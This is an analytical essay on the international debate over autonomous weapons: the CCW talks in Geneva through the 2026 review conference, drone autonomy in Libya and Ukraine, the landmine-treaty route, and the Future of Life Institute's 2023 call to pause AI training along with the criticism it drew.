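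In May 2014 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had 51 member organisations in 24 countries. By August 2019 it had 113 in 57 countries, and 26 states had endorsed a total ban. That month Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary who had led the Pentagon's push into AI, attacked the campaign at a conference. *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’* (Breaking Defense, 2019) reports that he said the weapon the campaign described, one that chooses its own targets without supervision, did not exist and might not be feasible, and that there was no evidence a Western army would use it. He said campaigners were willing to "sacrifice the lives of American servicemen and women" and accept more civilian casualties to prevent such a weapon, which he called immoral.

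The weapon does not exist and no Western army wants it, so Work's argument that banning it could lead to American deaths now depended on his further claim that the wording of the proposed ban was too broad. He said the ban would prohibit software that helps analysts, artillerymen and pilots find targets more precisely, which helps prevent both friendly fire and civilian deaths.

Wareham replied that Work had misunderstood the campaign, which wanted a treaty requiring meaningful human control. Such a treaty would probably allow software that advises a person who then makes the decision. Work's charge therefore has much less force against the ban Wareham described than against a badly drafted one. She readily agreed that the weapons did not exist yet, since a preemptive ban was meant to keep them from ever existing.

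Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who supported a ban but did not belong to the campaign, thought it unreasonable to call people immoral because they judged the probabilities differently. He agreed with Work that robot tanks and fighter jets were not the greatest danger. He worried more about cheap drones, which terrorists or brutal governments could release in swarms to kill many people. He suggested that Work propose treaty language that would protect useful applications but still prevent such weapons of mass destruction.

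Work also warned of a harm for which he had no observed case. He asked his audience to imagine an AI system in a Chinese command centre that wrongly concludes the Americans are about to attack and recommends striking first. He found this far more alarming than any single autonomous weapon, and he may well be right.

Events have since weakened Work's claim about feasibility. The reported Ukrainian drone attack near Bakhmut came only five years after he spoke, and twelve years after Human Rights Watch predicted such weapons within decades. The Russian drone strike at Zaporizhzhia followed in 2026. Neither case shows that the US military would use such weapons, the part of his prediction he was most confident about.

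### Bad effects and the objection in principle

Campaigners often combined two kinds of objection. They predicted that autonomous weapons would cause harms such as more civilian deaths, crimes for which nobody is held responsible, and wars that start too easily. They also held that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however well it performs. Better technology could eventually prevent many of those harms, but it could not answer the second objection.

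Heyns thought that even if autonomous weapons obeyed the law and saved lives on balance, it might still be wrong to use them, including against enemy soldiers. If it was wrong, he wrote, "no other consideration can justify" deploying them. On this view, a human must decide to kill and feel responsible for each life lost. Heyns cited the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the laws of war already imply such a requirement, so any death without a human decision behind it is arbitrary.

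Anderson and Waxman admitted that this was difficult to answer, because one either accepts the principle or does not, and they did not. They thought that what matters morally is how reliably a weapon keeps to the law, and that whether a person or a machine selects the targets is secondary. They expected that people who had grown used to driverless cars and robot surgeons would come to agree. Heyns had already argued that surgical robots are a poor comparison, since nobody builds them to decide to kill. He observed that societies let machines judge whether a tennis ball is out but do not let them decide court cases.

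Some opponents of the weapons came to rely mainly on principle. The philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes in *Robots and respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics had acknowledged, but he defends an objection that does not depend on consequences. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell bases the case for a ban on legal principles that derive from morality and that states may not reinterpret when a new weapon makes them inconvenient.

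The charge of speculation is strongest against the objections about effects. Doctors had known what a laser would do, but nobody in 2012 could observe how robots would perform in the 2030s. Anderson and Waxman were right that nobody had grounds to declare that machines would never pass the legal tests. But the benefits were speculative too. Anyone who dismisses the predicted harms because nobody has observed them must also dismiss Arkin's hope of saving civilians and Work's claim that a ban would lead to deaths. The dispute is then about who should bear the risk of being wrong. Heyns placed that risk on those who wanted to deploy the weapons, while Anderson and Waxman placed it on those who wanted to ban them.

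The objection in principle does not depend on how well the weapons will work, so their lack of a track record does not weaken it. But the case for acting now still rests on a prediction that armies will build the weapons and then refuse to give them up.

A person's objection to autonomous weapons also affects what kind of law they should want. Someone who objects only to the effects has no reason to keep forbidding a weapon once it has passed the tests, so they should prefer a moratorium or a conditional prohibition. Arkin reasoned this way when he said he would accept a ban if the machines could not reduce civilian deaths. A permanent ban on the whole class is much easier to defend on principle, but people who defend it that way must accept that, if Arkin turns out to be right, soldiers will kill some civilians whom a machine would not have killed.

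## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Campaigners took their demand to the CCW, the treaty under which states had banned blinding lasers in 1995. In November 2013, six months after Heyns proposed his moratorium, the treaty's members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and in May 2014 diplomats and experts met in Geneva for four days. Governments have discussed the subject there every year since. Over the same period, armies began using drones that can finish an attack without a pilot, and campaigners went from asking for a ban on one future weapon to asking for a mixture of bans and rules.

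### How one state can stop a decision

Members of the CCW decide by consensus, so a proposal passes if nobody objects. A government can let through a text it dislikes, but any one of the 128 members can block it. Many international bodies settle disagreements by majority vote, but the CCW cannot, as Løvold (2026) points out in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

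The consensus rule also covers the agenda, the rules of procedure and the timetable, so a government that dislikes a proposal can use up the time for discussing it without arguing against it. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible".

The consensus rule makes sense because most of the states that build advanced weapons belong to the CCW, and a limit they have all accepted will restrain the armies that matter most. Members agreed to such a limit on blinding lasers in 1995, once the United States dropped its objection. They have passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. They added a protocol in 2003, but it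 covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war and does not ban any weapon.

### Informal meetings and eleven principles

The meetings of 2014, 2015 and 2016 were informal, so delegates could exchange views but not draft anything binding. In December 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. Any member could take part. Despite the group's name, most participants were diplomats speaking for their governments, and they too worked by consensus.

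In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the selection and attack of targets. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the states that opposed it. The group settled for principles instead, and the CCW's members adopted eleven in November 2019.

According to the principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should check whether new weapons are legal and consider the risk that terrorists might acquire them. Measures should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology, and the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the subject.

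These principles did not require any army to give up or change a weapon. They commit states to human responsibility, and a commander can be responsible for a machine while barely controlling it. But Russia and the United States had both accepted the principles, so supporters of a treaty could at least argue about what responsibility requires instead of whether it matters.

### A Turkish drone in Libya

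In March 2021, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya published a report that briefly discussed the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. A year earlier, forces of the Tripoli government had driven back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating convoys. It added that these systems could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

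The panel did not say that any particular drone had chosen its own target or killed anybody, although many newspapers reported the attack as the first time an autonomous weapon had killed someone. The panel was investigating breaches of the embargo, and it established that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya in breach of it. The passage describes what the drone could do, but it mentions remotely piloted aircraft and autonomous munitions in the same sentence, so a reader cannot tell which attacked the convoys. STM's chief executive later said that the Kargu could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, although the company had advertised the drone's autonomous abilities.

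Investigators may never learn whether a person or the drone's software chose the target. A Kargu is the same aircraft whether it is under manual control or selecting its own targets, and the wreckage would look much the same. Investigators would need the drone's software records or its crew's testimony to tell the difference. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would face the same problem. It did not arise with blinding lasers, because a laser's power and design indicate a good deal about its purpose.

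### From a ban to the two-tier approach

Supporters of a treaty had high hopes for the CCW's review conference in December 2021, because these conferences happen only every five years and can authorise negotiations. The United States had suggested a voluntary code of conduct instead of a treaty. Delegates could not agree to start negotiations. They gave the expert group ten more days of meetings in 2022, with instructions to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Stop Killer Robots complained that this fell "shockingly short" after eight years of discussions.

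By then the demand was shifting from a total ban to a mix of prohibition and regulation. The total ban that Human Rights Watch had asked for in 2012 was simple to explain, but it left unclear how to treat ship defences such as the Phalanx and the many weapons that fall between a guided missile and a robot soldier. In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Campaigners and many governments, including those of France and Germany, came to favour some version of this two-tier approach. In 2023 Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty along the same lines by 2026.

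Governments that agree on two tiers may still disagree about which weapons belong in the first. Guterres proposed to ban weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with the laws of war. Weapons that cannot comply are already illegal, so a ban limited to them would not require a state to give up anything it could lawfully use. The United States and six allies submitted draft articles in 2023 that mostly limited their prohibitions to such weapons. The ICRC would go further and forbid any autonomous weapon that targets people, including one that might someday tell soldiers from civilians reliably, so states would have to give up weapons they could otherwise lawfully use.

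The two-tier approach also made the demand less preemptive, because the second tier's rules would apply to weapons that navies have had for decades, such as the Phalanx gun. The ban on weapons that target people would still come before most armies had any. The campaign's message became somewhat less clear, but opponents could no longer accuse the campaign of wanting to outlaw the Phalanx, and governments that would never have signed a total ban could join in.

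### Jamming in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave armies a practical reason to automate the last part of an attack. Both sides rely on small drones that a pilot steers through a video link. Jammers can block that link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The link is weakest near the target, because soldiers place jammers there and hills and buildings block the radio signal as the drone descends. A pilot may fly several kilometres without trouble, then lose the picture a few hundred metres from the target.

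Engineers on both sides responded with software called terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. The drone's computer then tracks the marked shape from one camera frame to the next and steers towards it, so jamming the link no longer stops the drone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Even half that gain would give a commander who is short of drones and pilots a strong reason to want the software.

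Such a drone carries a camera, a processor and software that can follow an object, but it is not yet an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. If engineers add code that recognises tanks or people, the drone can look for a target itself if the link drops before the pilot has marked one. The drone that exploded at Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had roughly this capability. Anderson and Waxman predicted in 2012 that armies would automate one function after another, partly because of jamming, and Ukraine has proved them largely right.

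Drone makers in Ukraine can already see that an autonomous drone gets through jamming when one piloted by radio often doesn't, which gives them an immediate reason to field autonomous weapons. But armies can also get around jamming without letting the drone choose its target. Since 2024 both sides have flown many drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them. Jammers can't affect the cable, so a pilot stays in control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag on trees. Armies have used both solutions, and a rule against autonomous targeting would have made the cable more attractive by comparison without leaving anyone defenceless.

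Pressure also comes from outside the war. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before states met to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

### Votes in New York, delay in Geneva

Supporters of a treaty, led by Austria, turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution and no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly voted by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. Russia and India voted against it. A second resolution, 79/62, passed a year later by 166 to 3 and led to consultations in New York in May 2025. The United States supported both resolutions but voted against a third in 2025.

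These votes showed that only a handful of states opposed discussing new rules. Campaigners sometimes read more into the majorities than that, but Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and a government can vote for consultations without wanting a treaty.

In November 2023, the CCW's members told their expert group in Geneva to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". At the New York consultations, the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* described this as "a carefully crafted formula". It allowed the members to draft together without agreeing on what kind of instrument they were drafting. A delegation that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as its first draft, and one that did not could regard them as guidelines.

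The experts kept working under the formula while the CCW's annual meetings broke down. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, so delegates met informally for three days. The following year the members cut the meeting from three days to one and skipped the general debate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

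The number of governments ready to negotiate was nevertheless rising. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 states, that the group's draft was good enough to start negotiations from. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which tracks governments' positions for Stop Killer Robots.

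### The expert report of September 2026

The group finished its work on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and adopted a report by consensus. Its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week. The agreed elements included a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility.

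The draft was stronger a few weeks earlier, before American and Russian negotiators removed provisions on ethics and oversight, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The article is a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post investigation that relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. At the September meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations, which it didn't name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

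Even the stronger draft had not banned autonomous weapons that target people directly, which was the ban many campaigners cared about most. Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) asked states to keep the existing elements and add this ban, along with a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

The report's most surprising achievement was its description of the weapons, because states had argued about a definition from the beginning. Under this description, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technology "operating together", which can find, choose and attack a target, and kill people, without a human operator stepping in. The lawyer Aurel Sari finds in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this wording leaves key questions open.

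Sari's main concern is the phrase "operating together". Earlier versions, such as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination", which suggested that a component counted as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station did not count. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and any of several launchers may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new wording might cover every part of the network that is *capable* of contributing. States might then have to carry out a legal weapons review of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon. Sari doubts the chair's assurance to delegates that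 the new phrase meant much the same as the old one.

Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress the group had made but was "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". The review conference in November was to decide whether to launch them.

### Five days in November 2026

Governments arrived in Geneva with two timetables for a binding agreement, one aiming for a treaty within a year and the other setting a deadline of 2028. On 22 October, 50 states had called for a strict negotiating mandate. Ireland, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed for the shorter timetable. A plan from a group led by Ireland would have given experts 25 days, over three sessions in 2027, to draft a protocol for that year's annual meeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous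 Weapons Talks* (2026).

Early in the week, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, while about a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument of some kind (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

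Austria, one of the supporters, had argued in September that the technology was moving too fast for more delay and that, without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. It also thought another round of discussion would settle nothing, because states resolve their differences only when they have to agree on a text. Guterres had asked for negotiations to begin in 2026, and the ICRC wanted binding rules within a year.

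Russia took nearly the opposite position, and its delegate told the September meeting that existing law already covered weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no convincing case for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". Russia said such weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that human control was important but each state should decide what form it took. It wanted the expert group to continue as a forum for discussion and the subject to stay in the CCW, where Russia has a veto. It called talks elsewhere counterproductive.

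According to Bot Mutiny, the United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with the laws of war. In Geneva it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two European diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

The conference nearly failed over the role of observers before it reached any of this. The week before, two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, had ended without adopting their agendas because Russia would not proceed unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and unless any member could have them stopped. Its main target was the European Union, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland said the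 conditions would give Russia "a prospective veto" over what observers said, and the United States also objected. Russia then blocked the agenda on the first morning of the review conference. The other delegations got round this by negotiating informally, in private and without the observers.

They spent the rest of the week looking for wording that Russia and the United States would accept. Løvold's account shows how the text changed.

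| When | What states would do | What they would produce | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | a protocol, or "instrument or instruments" | mainly existing law, with new rules "where necessary" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol" | existing law in more detail, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | negotiate | a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts | still under discussion |
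| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | an instrument | "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate" | an instrument | not specified |

Few delegates seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. France's suggestion of a "hybrid document", part binding and part not, replaced it and had a clearer purpose. For some hours on Friday night the text provided for a hybrid document "with the presumption of a protocol", but then that phrase was removed too.

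At 2:00 on Saturday morning the delegates were no longer offering a treaty, but the text still included an instruction to negotiate and a mention of prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to both. According to rumors in the corridors, its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. By 3:30 the text contained neither. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The conference announced its decision at about 4:30.

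States agreed to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons under the laws of war, and the expert group must report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding or prohibit anything. Any member can block the result in 2028, just as in 2026. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but admitted that one might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News.

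Løvold thinks Russia and the United States got what they had sought. This is mostly right, though the United States had asked for five years and settled for two, and Russia had wanted only a forum for discussion. The 2026 agreement to elaborate "an instrument" also reused a verb from 2021, when states had agreed to elaborate "possible measures". That is a small step for five years in which the weapons went from being advertised to being used in battle.

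### Why there is no treaty

Campaigners usually blame the consensus rule, and the events of that Friday night give them a strong case. A majority wanted a binding protocol at the start of the week, and the CCW would probably have authorised negotiations if it decided by vote. But the same rule did not prevent the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, because the Pentagon had changed its mind. The rule lets a determined objector block an agreement, but it doesn't explain why anyone objects. A majority vote would also have produced a treaty that Russia and the United States could refuse to join.

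The dispute over definitions explains less of the talks' failure than it once seemed to. Anderson and Waxman had expected states never to agree on which step in a gradual process to forbid. For years some governments seemed to be talking about different machines. China, for example, called weapons unacceptable only if nobody could switch them off and they learned beyond what their makers intended, a description so narrow that almost no army would want a weapon that fit it. Yet in September 2026 every member accepted a common description, and two months later the conference broke down over whether to negotiate at all. The description is vague enough to cause trouble in any future negotiation, but it did not stop negotiations from starting.

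Military usefulness better explains the resistance to binding rules. Watts argued that states rarely give up an effective weapon, and most of the governments reported to have resisted binding rules build autonomous weapons or plan to. Israel made the Harpy, South Korea had its guard robots, and a Turkish company makes the Kargu. The war in Ukraine has since shown that autonomy can determine whether a drone reaches its target. The timing suggests some caution, though, because Russia, the United States and Israel already opposed a treaty in 2018, when nobody had much battlefield evidence. The expectation that the weapons would be useful was enough to make them resist, and the war later confirmed it.

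Rivalry between the great powers is harder to separate from usefulness, because a weapon is more valuable to an army whose enemy has it. Rivalry does not explain everything in Geneva, where Russia and the United States agreed on the substance despite opposing each other over the observers. A rival's weapon can also be a reason to want a treaty, as portable lasers were for the Pentagon in 1995. Such a treaty is attractive only if each side can tell whether the other is complying. This mattered less with lasers, because cheating offered little advantage. An army that secretly let its drones choose their own targets might gain a great deal, and the Libyan case shows how hard this would be to detect.

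The most likely explanation has two parts. First, a few powerful states expect to need these weapons and cannot verify that their rivals would give them up. Second, the CCW allows those states to decide for everyone. Moving the talks elsewhere would change only the second part.

### The landmine route

Many supporters of a treaty now want to leave the CCW. Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, said on the eve of the conference that Norway and other countries should prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions.

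The landmine treaty grew out of a similar failure. In 1996 the CCW's members could agree only on modest rules for mines. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Austria wrote the first drafts. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let them adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so the United States could not block it when the others refused the exceptions it wanted. In December, 122 states signed. Norway used the same method for cluster munitions after the CCW failed to act on them in 2006, and this produced a treaty in 2008.

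The landmine treaty achieved a good deal without Russia, China and the United States. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, trade in mines nearly stopped, and the United States followed most of the rules for many years without signing. If a ban on autonomous weapons worked as well, it would restrain dozens of armies and make the weapons embarrassing to sell. States could start negotiating one through the General Assembly or at their own conference, without Russia's consent.

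In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for this. All six countries border Russia, which has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. The five that left had kept the ban for years and destroyed their stocks, but they abandoned it when they came to believe that they might have to fight an enemy that had never accepted it.

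Most of the mine ban treaty's roughly 160 remaining members face no such threat, so the withdrawals don't show that the treaty was a mistake. They do show that a treaty without the major military powers is weakest among countries that feel threatened by one of those powers. An autonomous weapons treaty would probably have this weakness from the beginning. Finland could give up its mines when a Russian attack seemed remote, but governments in eastern Europe would have to decide about autonomous drones with the war in Ukraine still fresh in memory and good evidence that the drones work.

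Supporters could make the treaty easier to keep by limiting it to weapons that target people, leaving armies free to use autonomous drones against tanks and artillery. This would fit the two-tier approach and would still allow the drones that a threatened state needs most. It would be hard to police, because a drone that can recognise a tank may need only different software to recognise a soldier. The landmine treaty was easier to police because its members could count the mines in a warehouse and blow them up.

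## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI training

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The institute had organised a widely signed letter against autonomous weapons in 2015. In 2020 one of its leaders argued that controlling those weapons would prepare governments to control general AI.

### From weapons to general AI

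The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the weapons letter at a conference in Buenos Aires, according to Tegmark (2015) in *Open letter on AI weapons*. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) expected the weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades", and thought an arms race was almost certain if one major power pressed ahead. Because the weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare materials, the signatories expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators. They wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would probably still have allowed ship defences such as the Phalanx.

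The Future of Life Institute (2015) counted 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people who signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, signed it. Most researchers had little to lose by signing, because they did not build weapons and did not want weapons to give their field a bad name.

Anthony Aguirre, who was the institute's executive director by 2023, connected the weapons to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), he called the governance of autonomous weapons a "dry-run" for the governance of AGI and listed seven parallels:

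- Competitors naturally fall into a race, and the race is dangerous.
- Armed forces are certain to be involved with the weapons and may be involved with AGI.
- National governments are certain to be involved with the weapons and likely to be involved with AGI.
- Developers will probably work in secret, and some of what they learn may be dangerous to publish.
- Both technologies raise serious questions about ethics and responsibility, perhaps more obviously with weapons.
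- People may be unable to predict or control what the systems do.
- Early versions are dangerous because they work badly, and later ones because they work well.

Aguirre also thought it was much easier to build a weapon that kills effectively than one that obeys the law. He saw this as an example of the general problem that engineers can make an AI system capable before they can make it behave well.

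Aguirre considered autonomous weapons "the easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to cooperate. Most AI researchers opposed an arms race, the public disliked the weapons, and few if any manufacturers yet profited from the kinds a treaty might ban. International bodies such as the OECD were already working on AI, but they left out military questions to make agreement easier. He thought governments would therefore get no practice at bargaining over national power, the hardest kind.

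Some readers were unconvinced. One saw at least a 30 per cent chance that the first powerful AGI would come out of scientific work or profitable services, where a treaty about warfare would be of little use. This reader also feared that a weapons treaty would use up the goodwill needed for later agreements. Aguirre replied that one agreement usually makes the next easier, but conceded that the weapons work would matter less if private companies developed AGI. Private companies have built the leading systems, and the weapons talks have not yet produced the first success he hoped for.

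### What the institute asked for

The pause letter appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then widely considered the most powerful AI model. Institute staff wrote it after consulting Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Companies could keep selling their existing systems, and most AI research could continue. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors".

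The letter did not define "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by the compute used in training, so that a pause could apply to every training run above some threshold. The institute did not propose a number, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it had used for GPT-4. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the institute's brief for governments, cited an outside estimate that GPT-4 had used about eight times as much compute as the next largest model, which would mean that only OpenAI had trained a model at that scale.

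During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that the labs followed them. The rules had to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would work on making existing systems more accurate and easier to understand. Developers would also help policymakers set up regulators, track large concentrations of compute and make companies liable for the harm their systems cause.

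The signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs did not stop quickly. They did not explain how governments would enforce it, but the policy brief proposed some methods three weeks later. Governments would monitor data centres and require a risk assessment for access to large amounts of compute. Chips would carry software that alerted regulators to unauthorised training runs.

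The institute was inconsistent about when the pause should end. The letter set a minimum of six months, and most of the public argument was about that period. But in the policy brief, the institute said it had asked labs to pause until they had rules that ensured safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Under those terms, the pause was a conditional ban that might have lasted for years, since nobody knew how to demonstrate that kind of safety for a system more powerful than GPT-4.

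The signatories also quoted OpenAI to support the pause. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had said that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. The signatories agreed and wrote that "that point is now."

### Present harms and imagined ones

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023). In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, she and her co-authors criticised the letter for "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful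 digital minds". They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as marking synthetic images and text. The research institute DAIR, summarising the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, added that the real harms come from people and companies deploying automated systems, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency and exploitative labour practices.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*). Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the letter cited, told Reuters that AI could worsen threats such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

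The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns were not mutually exclusive and that it already supported laws against present harms. The letter had mentioned propaganda and lost jobs before it mentioned loss of control. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

In the weapons debate, the people who called the harm speculative mostly wanted armies to remain free to build autonomous weapons, but Mitchell and Myers West wanted stricter rules for AI companies, starting with the products already on sale. Their objection was mainly about priorities, and it left open whether the larger danger was real. The objection would be strong if worrying about future systems crowds out rules for present ones, but neither side had much evidence about that in 2023.

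### Whether rivals would catch up

Some critics thought a pause would mostly help OpenAI's competitors. Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that it would freeze OpenAI's product while other companies, including some that employed signatories, improved theirs. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had not helped draft the letter and that it was "not about one company".

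Others worried about rival countries. In *Don't be fooled. The call to pause AI research is purely symbolic*, Bernoff expected governments to refuse to give up their lead and thought an international agreement would take about a decade. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", and that nobody wins by building an uncontrollable system.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has since modelled how long a paused leader stays ahead. In the main scenario, a rival that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. At first, 81 per cent of the rival's progress comes from learning from the leader, but it has less to learn as the gap closes. A rival with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,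 and the model describes systems far more advanced than those of 2023. Still, it suggests that the institute's answer applied better to countries short of chips than to a company like Google, which had plenty.

A pause that everyone observed would have stopped Google at the level of GPT-4 too. OpenAI would have lost its lead, but no competitor could have overtaken it. For the public, the more serious danger was that someone would ignore the pause or cheat. Gan finds that this danger grows with time, because compute keeps accumulating and a secret project can reach the level where others stopped more quickly. After a two-year pause, the rival in the main scenario needs 5.7 months to catch up instead of 12.

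### Whether a pause stores up faster progress

A pause on training does not stop engineers from making better chips or companies from buying more of them. When the pause ends, developers could immediately use all the chips they have accumulated, and AI might improve abruptly. This is called a hardware or compute overhang.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used the overhang argument a month before the letter to defend building AGI soon. *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that shorter timelines seemed likely to mean slower progress at the critical stage "due to less of a compute overhang". Critics there suspected that he was rationalising what OpenAI wanted to do anyway. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argues that a company worried about an overhang should not be trying to increase the supply of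 chips. Its author later pointed out that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. This casts doubt on OpenAI's sincerity, but the argument could still be right.

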